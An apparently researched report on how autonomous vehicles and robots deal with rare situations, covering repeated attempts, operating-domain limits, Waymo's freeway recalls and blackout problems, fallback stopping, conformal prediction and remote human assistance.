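No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed before Claude and Levent Alpöge produced one. Their proof therefore refutes the strong claim that a model trained on existing data can only handle what that data already covers. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But no amount of guidance from one mathematician would have produced this proof if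 novelty alone were enough to make current AI fail.

### One success or every first attempt

In those six months, 32 of the 100 problems on djbinder's list were solved. That rate is acceptable in mathematics, because a failed proof wastes only time and computing power and mathematicians can keep trying, but it would be disastrous for a robotaxi handling new situations.

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a checker recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

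1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance p that one attempt solves a problem is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts will solve it more than 99% of the time. A system that has to act on n new situations, with one attempt at each and the same p, gets all of them right with probability p^n. At the shirt-folding robot's 80% success rate, five attempts at one job would produce at least one success 99.97% of the time, but ten new jobs in a row would all succeed only about 11% of the time. At 99%, a hundred new situations would all go well about 37% of the time. The calculation overstates the benefit of repeated attempts if the model lacks an idea the problem requires, because the attempts may then all fail together.

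Nvidia's results for Alpamayo-R1 show how much a scoring method can overstate a driving model's accuracy. The model proposed six paths, and when Nvidia counted only the one closest to what the human driver did, the average error over six seconds was less than a metre. For the path the model rated most likely, the error was about two metres before reinforcement learning. Some of the other paths may also have been good driving, but a car on the road has to choose one without knowing what the human would have done.

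Cars do have checkers of a sort. Their software can test several paths before the car takes one, by predicting where everyone will be in the next few seconds and rejecting any path that leads to a collision. This catches many bad plans. Unlike Lean, however, such a checker depends on the car's own interpretation of the scene. If the software has misidentified the road worker's paddle as an ordinary stop sign, the predicted scene will contain the same error, and driving on will look safe.

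## Limiting where a system works and stopping when it is unsure

A developer who doesn't trust a car to interpret certain scenes correctly can keep the car away from them. This restriction works immediately, without the car having to learn anything. But someone has to describe in advance which scenes to avoid, and the car or its operator has to notice if the car ends up in one anyway.

### Drawing the boundary

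ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides terms for describing the conditions that make up a vehicle's operational design domain. It groups them into scenery (road types, junctions, roadworks), environment (weather, light, radio connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). A developer might specify motorways with speed limits up to 60 mph, in daylight and light rain, without roadworks.

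A developer can define a system's operating domain by listing what is allowed and excluding everything else, or by listing what is excluded and allowing everything else. The choice determines whether the domain includes rare situations that nobody listed. A road with an elephant on it, for example, would be outside the domain under the first approach and inside it under the second.

Waymo's domain in California is closer to the second kind. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) includes in the domain every type of road useful for ride-hailing, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it explicitly excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. Most of the practical limits come from what the letter calls dynamic operating parameters, which let Waymo restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, in certain weather or around certain road features. The permit alone therefore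 doesn't show which situations Waymo is routing around on a given day.

Some boundaries are easy to check. The car compares its position with a map, and the dispatch system can refuse a trip that would leave the permitted area. Forecasts warn of snow, and road agencies publish many planned closures. But no map shows a street that began to flood ten minutes ago, or a lane that a crew has just closed without telling anyone. The car has to recognise these with its own sensors, so enforcing a rule against driving on flooded roads, for example, depends on correctly detecting a rare situation.

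According to the recall notice *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), the software in 3,791 Waymo vehicles could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something unusual, but it didn't treat the road as closed. Waymo restricted its operations while it worked on a remedy. Nobody can list in advance the streets that will flood, so such a restriction also has to exclude many safe roads.

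Public officials can also restrict where self-driving cars operate during an emergency. Rules that California announced in 2026 let them electronically order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This helps with a fire or flood once someone has reported it.

### How Waymo's limits have moved

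Waymo launched its driverless ride-hailing service in the Phoenix area in 2020 (Los Angeles Times, 2025) and later expanded into California in stages. According to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the state's Public Utilities Commission approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023, parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, and San José in May 2025. In August 2026, it approved a large expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether the cars can drive safely in an area, had to approve each new area first.

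Waymo had permission to use freeways long before it offered public rides on them. When the commission's March 2024 approval allowed freeway driving, the company had tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). Its roughly 100 cars in Los Angeles avoided freeways until January 2025, when they were still confined to 79 square miles. Public freeway rides began in November 2025 in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. By then employees and their guests had been taking freeway rides for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

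Waymo also added airports one at a time, starting with Phoenix Sky Harbor, then San José in November 2025 and San Francisco in January 2026. In Dallas, it had carried nearly 150,000 people from an interest list by the time it opened the service to everyone, when airport terminals and freeways were still being tested or planned (Waymo, 2026).

By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gives the number as 13. Both list the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the places with freeway service.

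This growth is evidence of coverage, but counting cities overstates it. Waymo told the commission that its technology is "highly transferable to new environments", and a new city with familiar kinds of street may add few new kinds of situation. Freeways and snow are harder tests. Snow-covered roads were still outside the California domain in Waymo's 2026 letter, and freeways have gone in and out of the domain twice within a single year.

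### The freeway construction zones

On April 11, 2026, five months after Waymo began public freeway rides, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo reported these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road crews had planned the closures in advance, so a good data feed could in principle have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

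Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause resembles the original school bus fault, where one sensible rule overrode another.

Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo car on Highway 101 that month when it came to a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he told ABC7 Los Angeles (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Police followed the car. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* also describes vehicles driving through closed lanes at freeway speeds.

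Waymo stopped freeway driving again on May 19, decided on June 8 to issue a recall, and filed it on June 17. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. News reports such as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counted "at least 13" incidents. The 13 described in the filing caused no injuries or collisions, according to KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). The cars kept driving on ordinary streets.

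All 13 incidents happened on three days. Cars running the same software may well all misread the same closure, whereas 13 human drivers probably would not. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of closure confused the cars, and several cars can misread the same kind before anyone intervenes.

The remedy combined better driving with more routing around closures. Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones and gave them priority over other freeway hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which is useful because the software doesn't have to be sure before it acts. Staff got better ways to identify planned closures, and remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered one. Every affected vehicle had the new software by June 29.

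According to the filing, the return to freeways began on June 25, but Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that public rides resumed only at the end of July, beginning in Phoenix. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said at the time that the service would include "areas with construction". Waymo was therefore claiming to have covered the problem, at least well enough to stop avoiding it.

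On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Starting November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson said the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that had followed the May 18 incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

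Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. It has also recalled its whole driverless fleet, partly over closed freeway lanes. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to California's freeways. The DMV has given no timetable.

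These restrictions work, since a car that never joins a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. But they also exclude many safe miles. Only a tiny share of freeway miles were dangerous, and nothing on the map distinguished them from the rest, so Waymo stopped all public freeway rides for about ten weeks in the summer. A company can exclude only what it can identify beforehand, and Waymo's cars failed to identify the miles that caused trouble in May even when they reached them.

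### Stopping is also a manoeuvre

When a Level 4 car meets conditions outside its limits, or something breaks, its fallback should bring it to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives, and stopping may still be dangerous. A car stopped in the fast lane can be hit from behind, and stopping on a railway crossing is even more dangerous. If a fleet stops all at once, it can block a city's junctions, as happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

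The car therefore has to choose between stopping where it is and driving on to a better place. Even a short drive may be unwise if its brakes are failing, but it can probably reach a side street if the only problem is that the rain has become too heavy. Both choices require the car to identify what has gone wrong and what is around it, when it may be less able than usual to do so.

A system can cause harm by choosing the wrong way to stop, as a crash in San Francisco showed on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but also hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and severely injuring her.

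Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them as a person. Pulling over after a light scrape is good practice because it gets the car and its passengers out of traffic. Here the fallback caused much of the harm because the software had misjudged what happened in the crash.

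Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a few million miles without a driver at the time, so road testing alone would probably have missed the fault. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

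A simpler rule, such as never moving after a collision, would have protected this pedestrian. It would also leave cars stopped in traffic after every minor collision, even a bumped mirror, and other vehicles would hit some of the stopped cars.

### How much doubt should make a system stop

Suppose the probability that the car's intended action is wrong is p, a mistake costs L, and stopping costs c. The expected cost of acting is p·L, so the car should act when

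p < c / L

and otherwise stop. If a mistake is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. Chow derived the general form of this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). On a freeway, where stopping is more dangerous, c is larger, and the car should tolerate more doubt before it stops. The Cruise crash is a case where the rule's simplest form breaks down, because the cost of the fallback depended on the very thing the car had misunderstood.

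Researchers call a system that may decline to answer a selective predictor. They judge it by the share of cases it attempts and by its error rate on those. (They call that share "coverage", which is narrower than the word's meaning in this report, because an attempted case can still go wrong.) Suppose a car meets 1,000 unusual scenes and ranks them by how confident it is:

| Rule | Scenes attempted | Mistakes | Error rate among those attempted |
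|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt everything | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Decline the least confident 50 | 950 | 8 | 0.84% |
| Decline the least confident 200 | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |

Declining the first 50 scenes prevents 12 mistakes. Declining another 150 prevents only six more, so the number of scenes declined per mistake prevented rises from about four to 25. The last two mistakes occur among the scenes the car is most confident about. If it is 99.9% confident that a road worker's paddle is an ordinary stop sign, a stricter threshold will make it decline many easy scenes before that one.

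The method also depends on how reliable the car's confidence is. The car has to estimate p, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases, which are the cases where the threshold is needed.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold based on how much confidence a model gave to the right answer in past cases, rather than taking its stated confidence at face value. Ren and colleagues used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) for KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions.

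The model first lists several possible actions, including "none of the above", and gives each a probability. Before putting the robot to work, the researchers collect n calibration tasks with known right actions. Each task gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model did badly. To limit failures to a share ε of tasks, they sort the scores and take the one at position

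k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. In use, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action is left, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks a person to choose.

With 19 calibration tasks and a permitted failure rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.80, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.20. Suppose someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.10 to everything else. Two actions pass, so the robot asks. If the probabilities had been 0.85 for the plastic bowl and 0.10 for the metal one, it would have picked up the plastic bowl without asking.

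The guarantee works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than q, in which case the right action is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces a larger q, so the robot keeps more actions and asks more often.

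The guarantee applies to the robot and the person together, and holds only if the person chooses correctly. A robot that asked for help with every task would also meet it, so Ren and colleagues measured how often the robot needed help. They found that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. When KnowNo does ask, it routes around the situation by leaving the choice to the person.

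The guarantee is also only an average over tasks, which is a serious weakness for a system with a long tail of rare situations. Suppose one request in 20 is of an unusual kind, and the robot gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its success rate is 95%, above the 90% target, even though it fails every difficult request.

Conformal prediction also needs more data for stricter targets. If the permitted failure rate is one in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 calibration tasks. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the method has to keep every possible action and ask every time. A target of one in a million takes about a million tasks.

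### When conditions shift

The ranking argument fails if the new task comes from a different source. Suppose the robot moves to a household where people use unfamiliar names for things, and the right action now scores above 0.80 in 30% of tasks instead of 10%. The success rate drops to about 70%, and the calculation does not detect the change. The robot may not ask more questions, because a model that is confidently wrong leaves only one action on its list.

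*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) deals with part of this by giving more weight to calibration tasks that resemble the new setting. The weight is a task's probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one, the same kind of ratio as in importance sampling. As with importance sampling, this doesn't help if no calibration task resembles what the robot now faces. The method also assumes that the right answer to any given task hasn't changed.

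Another approach adjusts the threshold as the robot works. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès make the system more cautious after each failure and slightly less cautious after each success. For a target failure rate of 10%, one version would raise q by 0.09 when the right action was missing from the list and lower it by 0.01 when it was there. These adjustments cancel out at one failure for every nine successes. Over a long run, the failure rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

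That method needs to know after each task whether the right action was on the list, and people don't always give a robot that feedback. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Zhao and colleagues developed a version that works with occasional feedback. They used it for robots whose human teacher changes how a task should be done, and the robots asked for more help after the change. This is useful for gradual or lasting changes, but it can do little about an event that happens once a year, because the robot has to fail before it becomes more cautious, and it will be less cautious again long before the next event.

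In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha and colleagues focus on keeping a safe response available. A fast monitor compares the robot's observations with records of normal operation. When something looks unusual, a slower language model assesses whether it matters and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the robot moves only in ways that keep several fallbacks within reach. A drone, for instance, might stay close enough to more than one landing place. The robot therefore plans how to stop before it needs to, which neither a threshold nor a guarantee provides by itself. But the monitor can miss a dangerous scene made entirely of familiar things.

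### Fences, brakes and robots that fall over

Factories limited where robots work decades before anyone defined an operational design domain for a car. A conventional industrial arm works inside a fenced cell, and opening the gate breaks a circuit, which stops the arm. The fence keeps out children, pets and almost everything else unexpected, much as a sandbox restricts what a software agent can access. The check at the boundary requires no judgement because it only detects whether the gate is open or closed.

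Stopping is usually simple as well. When the power goes off, brakes lock the arm's joints in place. This isn't always safe. For example, if the arm has pinned a person against a table, the brakes will keep them pinned. But engineers can deal with most of these exceptions when they design the cell, because they know what will be in it.

A walking humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone presses an emergency stop that cuts the power, the robot, which may weigh as much as an adult, falls over, possibly onto that person. To stop safely, it has to take a step, crouch or lower itself to the floor, which it may be unable to do if its sensors, software or motors have failed.

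The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced. In the meantime, companies can use the old solution of keeping robots away from people, as Agility Robotics has done with its humanoid Digit in warehouses. This lets Digit do useful work before anyone has solved the problem of falling, but a company that wants to sell humanoids for homes can't do the same.

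## Handing the hard cases to people

If a car can get instructions from a person, its developer doesn't have to prepare it for every rare situation before launch. Most robotaxi companies use remote assistance for this. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the help Aurora's driverless trucks receive to the help dispatchers already give human drivers.

### One request from start to finish

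Suppose a Waymo car reaches a street where cones block the right lane, and its software can't determine whether the left lane is open. The car sends a request with its camera views to a shared pool of human agents, and Waymo's system assigns the request to an available one certified for that type. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo says its cars may send a request even when they could confidently proceed. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

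Some requests need only a yes or no. For others, according to Waymo, as quoted by The Autopian, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. In an example from Changing Lanes, the agent replies that the left lane is open. The car checks the answer against its sensor data, then accepts it, asks for clarification, or refuses and stays where it is. In one case Waymo filmed, the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested path. Waymo says the average request takes "a matter of seconds", after which the agent returns to the pool.

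A separate team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries.

The car therefore makes the final decision about its movements, but this protects against only some bad advice. It can refuse a remote assistant's proposed path through a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but if it sends a question about whether a light is red because it can't tell, it has no way to check the answer. Koopman uses the red-light example to argue that a car can't be expected to catch every mistake its remote assistants make. In the Austin school bus case of January 2026, the car sent a question about the bus's signals, received the wrong answer and acted on it.

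### Advising a car and driving one

Delays matter much more in teleoperation, where the remote person drives the car using a picture that is already out of date. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about four metres at 30 mph and about 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. A remote operator can take over only when the car is at or below 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo has a more limited tool for cars stopped in a lane of a high-speed road. A human agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

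The distinction is clear for steering and braking but less clear for responsibility. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they aren't full teleoperators. Someone who tells a car that a light is green has made a driving decision, even if the car controls the accelerator.

### How many cars each person supports

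Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's staffing as of February 17, 2026. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Each week, the fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour supported about 340 miles of driving and 34 rides.

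At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, a human driver would take 17 hours to cover 340 miles, so remote assistance would need at most about 6% as much labour as ordinary driving. This estimate excludes rider support, the crews who fetch stranded cars, and the staff who clean and charge the fleet. The 43 vehicles include any that were parked or charging, so each agent had fewer moving cars to support.

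The figures don't show how often the cars request help. Seventy agents could spend all day answering short questions, or they could spend most of their shifts waiting so that someone is always free.

Cruise gave much more useful numbers in November 2023, shortly after California had suspended its permits. The company said a remote session began every four to five miles, each car was in a session 2% to 4% of the time, and it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. By these figures, an agent was busy between 30% and 80% of the time. Cruise also said its cars often opened a session before it was clear they needed one, and many sessions may therefore have been unnecessary.

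If Waymo's cars requested help as often as Cruise's did, 340 miles would produce 68 to 85 requests, or one every 42 to 53 seconds for each agent. An agent could keep up if each request took half a minute. So Waymo's staffing doesn't rule out the possibility that its cars request help as often as Cruise's did, although they may well need far less.

Ratios from other companies are even harder to interpret. Tesla didn't give one in its letter to Markey. The Chinese company Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. But a company can improve its ratio by counting parked cars, making riders wait longer for help or sending more cases to roadside crews.

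### What seven companies told Markey

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had written to seven companies on February 3 with 14 questions. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out the results. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. On other points, their answers differed:

| Company | Where agents work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
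|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | None |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | None |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | None |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad | 2 mph tool, used only in training |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | None |

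Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas. They make up about half its remote assistance workforce and must hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. The investigators consider the overseas staffing a safety risk, partly because of the longer delay. Waymo replies that network routes matter more than distance, and that its two American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. An extra tenth of a second would matter for steering, but it matters little when an agent takes several seconds to study a scene and answer.

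Knowledge of local road rules is a better reason for concern, although Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in them. But the best-documented mistake, the wrong answer about the Austin school bus, came from an agent in Michigan. The investigators cite that case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but they don't show how common such mistakes are. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles, while Waymo and May Mobility treated their answers to that question as confidential.

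Companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often requests occur. Waymo said that competitors could use the figures to learn about its engineering progress and growth plans. May Mobility said that its rate was constantly changing and that companies' figures weren't comparable. The concern about comparability is reasonable, since one company may count a routine check for litter in the cabin and another may not. But a company could define its own measure and publish it every quarter, which would at least show a trend.

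Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since dropped to about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. Because these figures are shares of requests, they don't show whether the cars now need help less often. Suppose there were originally 1,000 requests, 900 of them about obstacles. If the other 100 stayed the same, obstacle requests must have fallen to about six and the total to about 106. But if the total stayed at 1,000, then 60 would now concern obstacles and 940 something else.

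In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. He objects to the lack of federal standards and the companies' secrecy.

### Four conditions for useful help

Koopman also thinks remote assistance can be a good way to deal with rare situations if it meets four conditions. First, the car must detect when it needs help, which it won't do if it has misread a worker's paddle with high confidence.

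The person must then understand the scene, and a live view may not be enough. If the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or a pedestrian has disappeared near the bumper, the person may need to see what happened before the request. This can take tens of seconds. Third, the person must have enough time and control to fix the problem. Traffic keeps moving in the meantime, and company policy may forbid the manoeuvre that would help.

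The human agents' mistakes must be rare enough, because the car can't catch them all. Koopman recommends training, qualification and monitoring. The companies describe all three in their letters, and most also describe measures to limit fatigue, although these vary. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

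Koopman thinks that by relying on remote assistance, the industry is admitting it has failed to make cars that can handle the long tail of rare situations on their own. The companies had hoped that enough data would let their cars handle everything, and they turned to people when that took too long. He expects it to be a long time before robotaxis operate widely without remote assistants.

The companies respond that the vehicle is always in charge. Aurora says that if nobody answers a request, its truck can still make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If so, the person isn't needed to prevent a crash. But the truck may still need one to finish its trip, and stopping at the roadside routes around the problem rather than covering it. The companies' claim is about safety and control, so it could be true without refuting Koopman's, which is about whether the service can work without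 people. Still, his claim that the industry has conceded is too strong as a prediction. Companies that use people today may need fewer of them later, and Motional says it can turn paths its agents have reviewed into training data.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began going dark around noon. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours.

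In some cases, however, cars asked a remote agent to confirm that they could cross. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that these requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark intersections until someone answered. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, blamed the scale of the blackout and the cars' "cautious approach" to completely dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It was also getting dark, which may have made the intersections harder to interpret, though Waymo hasn't said so.

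At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended service and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove away by themselves after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest.

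Some accounts exaggerate the number of cars involved. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure is for stops, about two per vehicle, and it includes stops in heavy traffic as well as those caused by dark signals. But the figure doesn't show how long each stop lasted, and Waymo declined to tell city officials how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic.

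The consequences were serious even with the lower count. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The hotline was the city's main way to get a stalled car moved, and it failed at the same time as the cars' own requests for help.

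Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". The checks had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so most crossings went well, though some had a person's approval. The check was probably sensible when there were few cars, but it contributed to congestion when hundreds of cars needed it within an hour.

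Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems right about the backlog, since Waymo kept its service running for almost an hour after requests surged. But the cars' design also contributed, because the same circumstances made all of them depend on a limited number of people. Stanford CIS also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may not know which car has to move first.

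### Why pooled help fails suddenly

A pool of human agents can work well for months and then fail within an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that ten agents serve 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so that together they can answer 20 requests a minute. These numbers don't describe Waymo's actual workload. On a normal day, requests arrive independently at an average of ten a minute. More than 20 arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the agents soon catch up.

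Now suppose a blackout raises the rate to 32 a minute. The backlog grows by 12 requests a minute at first, then more slowly, because a waiting car can't send another request. It levels off when the cars still moving produce 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. At that point, 500 cars are moving and about 300 are stuck. Roughly tripling the requests has raised the typical wait from almost nothing to about 15 minutes.

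The long waits would almost disappear if cars requested help at half as many crossings, which would cut the rate to 16 requests a minute, or if there were twice as many agents. Operators could also take cars off the road before the backlog grows, as Zoox says it will do when its agents are too busy. Sharing agents among many cities helps only if the cities have trouble at different times, and it helps less if the agents in one city also have a local emergency to deal with.

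Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests and detect surges sooner. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, giving the cars enough context to cross dark intersections with fewer checks, and an alert goes off when requests about dark signals surge. Fewer checks are an improvement only if the cars were usually right. Even if the cars had made all 7,000 crossings safely and without human help, we could be 95% confident only that their failure rate was below about one in 2,300.

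The remedies also target a kind of emergency that has already happened. In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman says regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so a car might need more help just as it lost contact with the people who provide it.

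At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but wouldn't say how many people it had added. It also didn't commit to a proposal from two city departments that its software automatically receive their notices to avoid an area. The day before, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cites the incident as evidence that remote supervision has limits when the public needs urgent help. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

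### When requests fall but the work grows

Waymo says that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile. This doesn't necessarily mean that it needs fewer people. The amount of human work is

miles driven × requests per mile × human time per request

If requests per mile fall by half while miles quadruple, the total number of requests doubles. For example, a fleet that drives four million miles a week and requests help every 20 miles makes 200,000 requests. If it grows to 16 million miles and requests help every 40 miles, it makes 400,000.

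The business may do very well because the cost of help per ride has halved, but it is no closer to working without people. The number of vehicles per agent can be misleading in the same way. If Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 to 12,000 vehicles and each agent supported 86 instead of 43, about 140 people would be on duty instead of 70.

Waymo has grown quickly since February, so we can't use that month's staffing figures to determine how much human work its service needs now. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, compared with just over 400,000 across all its cities in February.

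The clearest sign that the need for human help was disappearing would be that people spent fewer total hours helping cars while the cars drove more miles. Those hours should include roadside retrievals, or a company could reduce them by sending a truck instead of answering a car's question. The service would also have to keep operating on the same kinds of road and in the same weather, without an increase in crashes, violations or long stops. Otherwise the company might have avoided hard places or told its cars to ask for help less often.

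It would also help to know how often a person's answer changed what the car did. If agents confirmed the car's plan 999 times in 1,000, the company could probably remove most of the checks, although the one correction might justify keeping them. Markey also asked for this figure, but none of the companies disclosed it.

### People behind robots

Robot companies rely on teleoperation more than robotaxi companies do. A robot arm can usually stop and wait without blocking an ambulance, and the operator's delay matters less at low speed.

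Handing hard cases to people suits warehouses because the cases are short and similar. When a robot arm can't find a way to pick up a crumpled parcel, it can send a picture to a person, who marks where to grip the parcel. Plus One Robotics, which sells such systems, has advertised that one person can supervise up to 50 robots. At ten seconds per request, one person can answer at most 360 an hour, or about seven for each of 50 arms. If each arm makes 1,000 picks an hour, it can request help on no more than about 0.7% of them. These speeds are illustrative, but they show that one person can supervise many robots only after the robots have become reliable at ordinary work.

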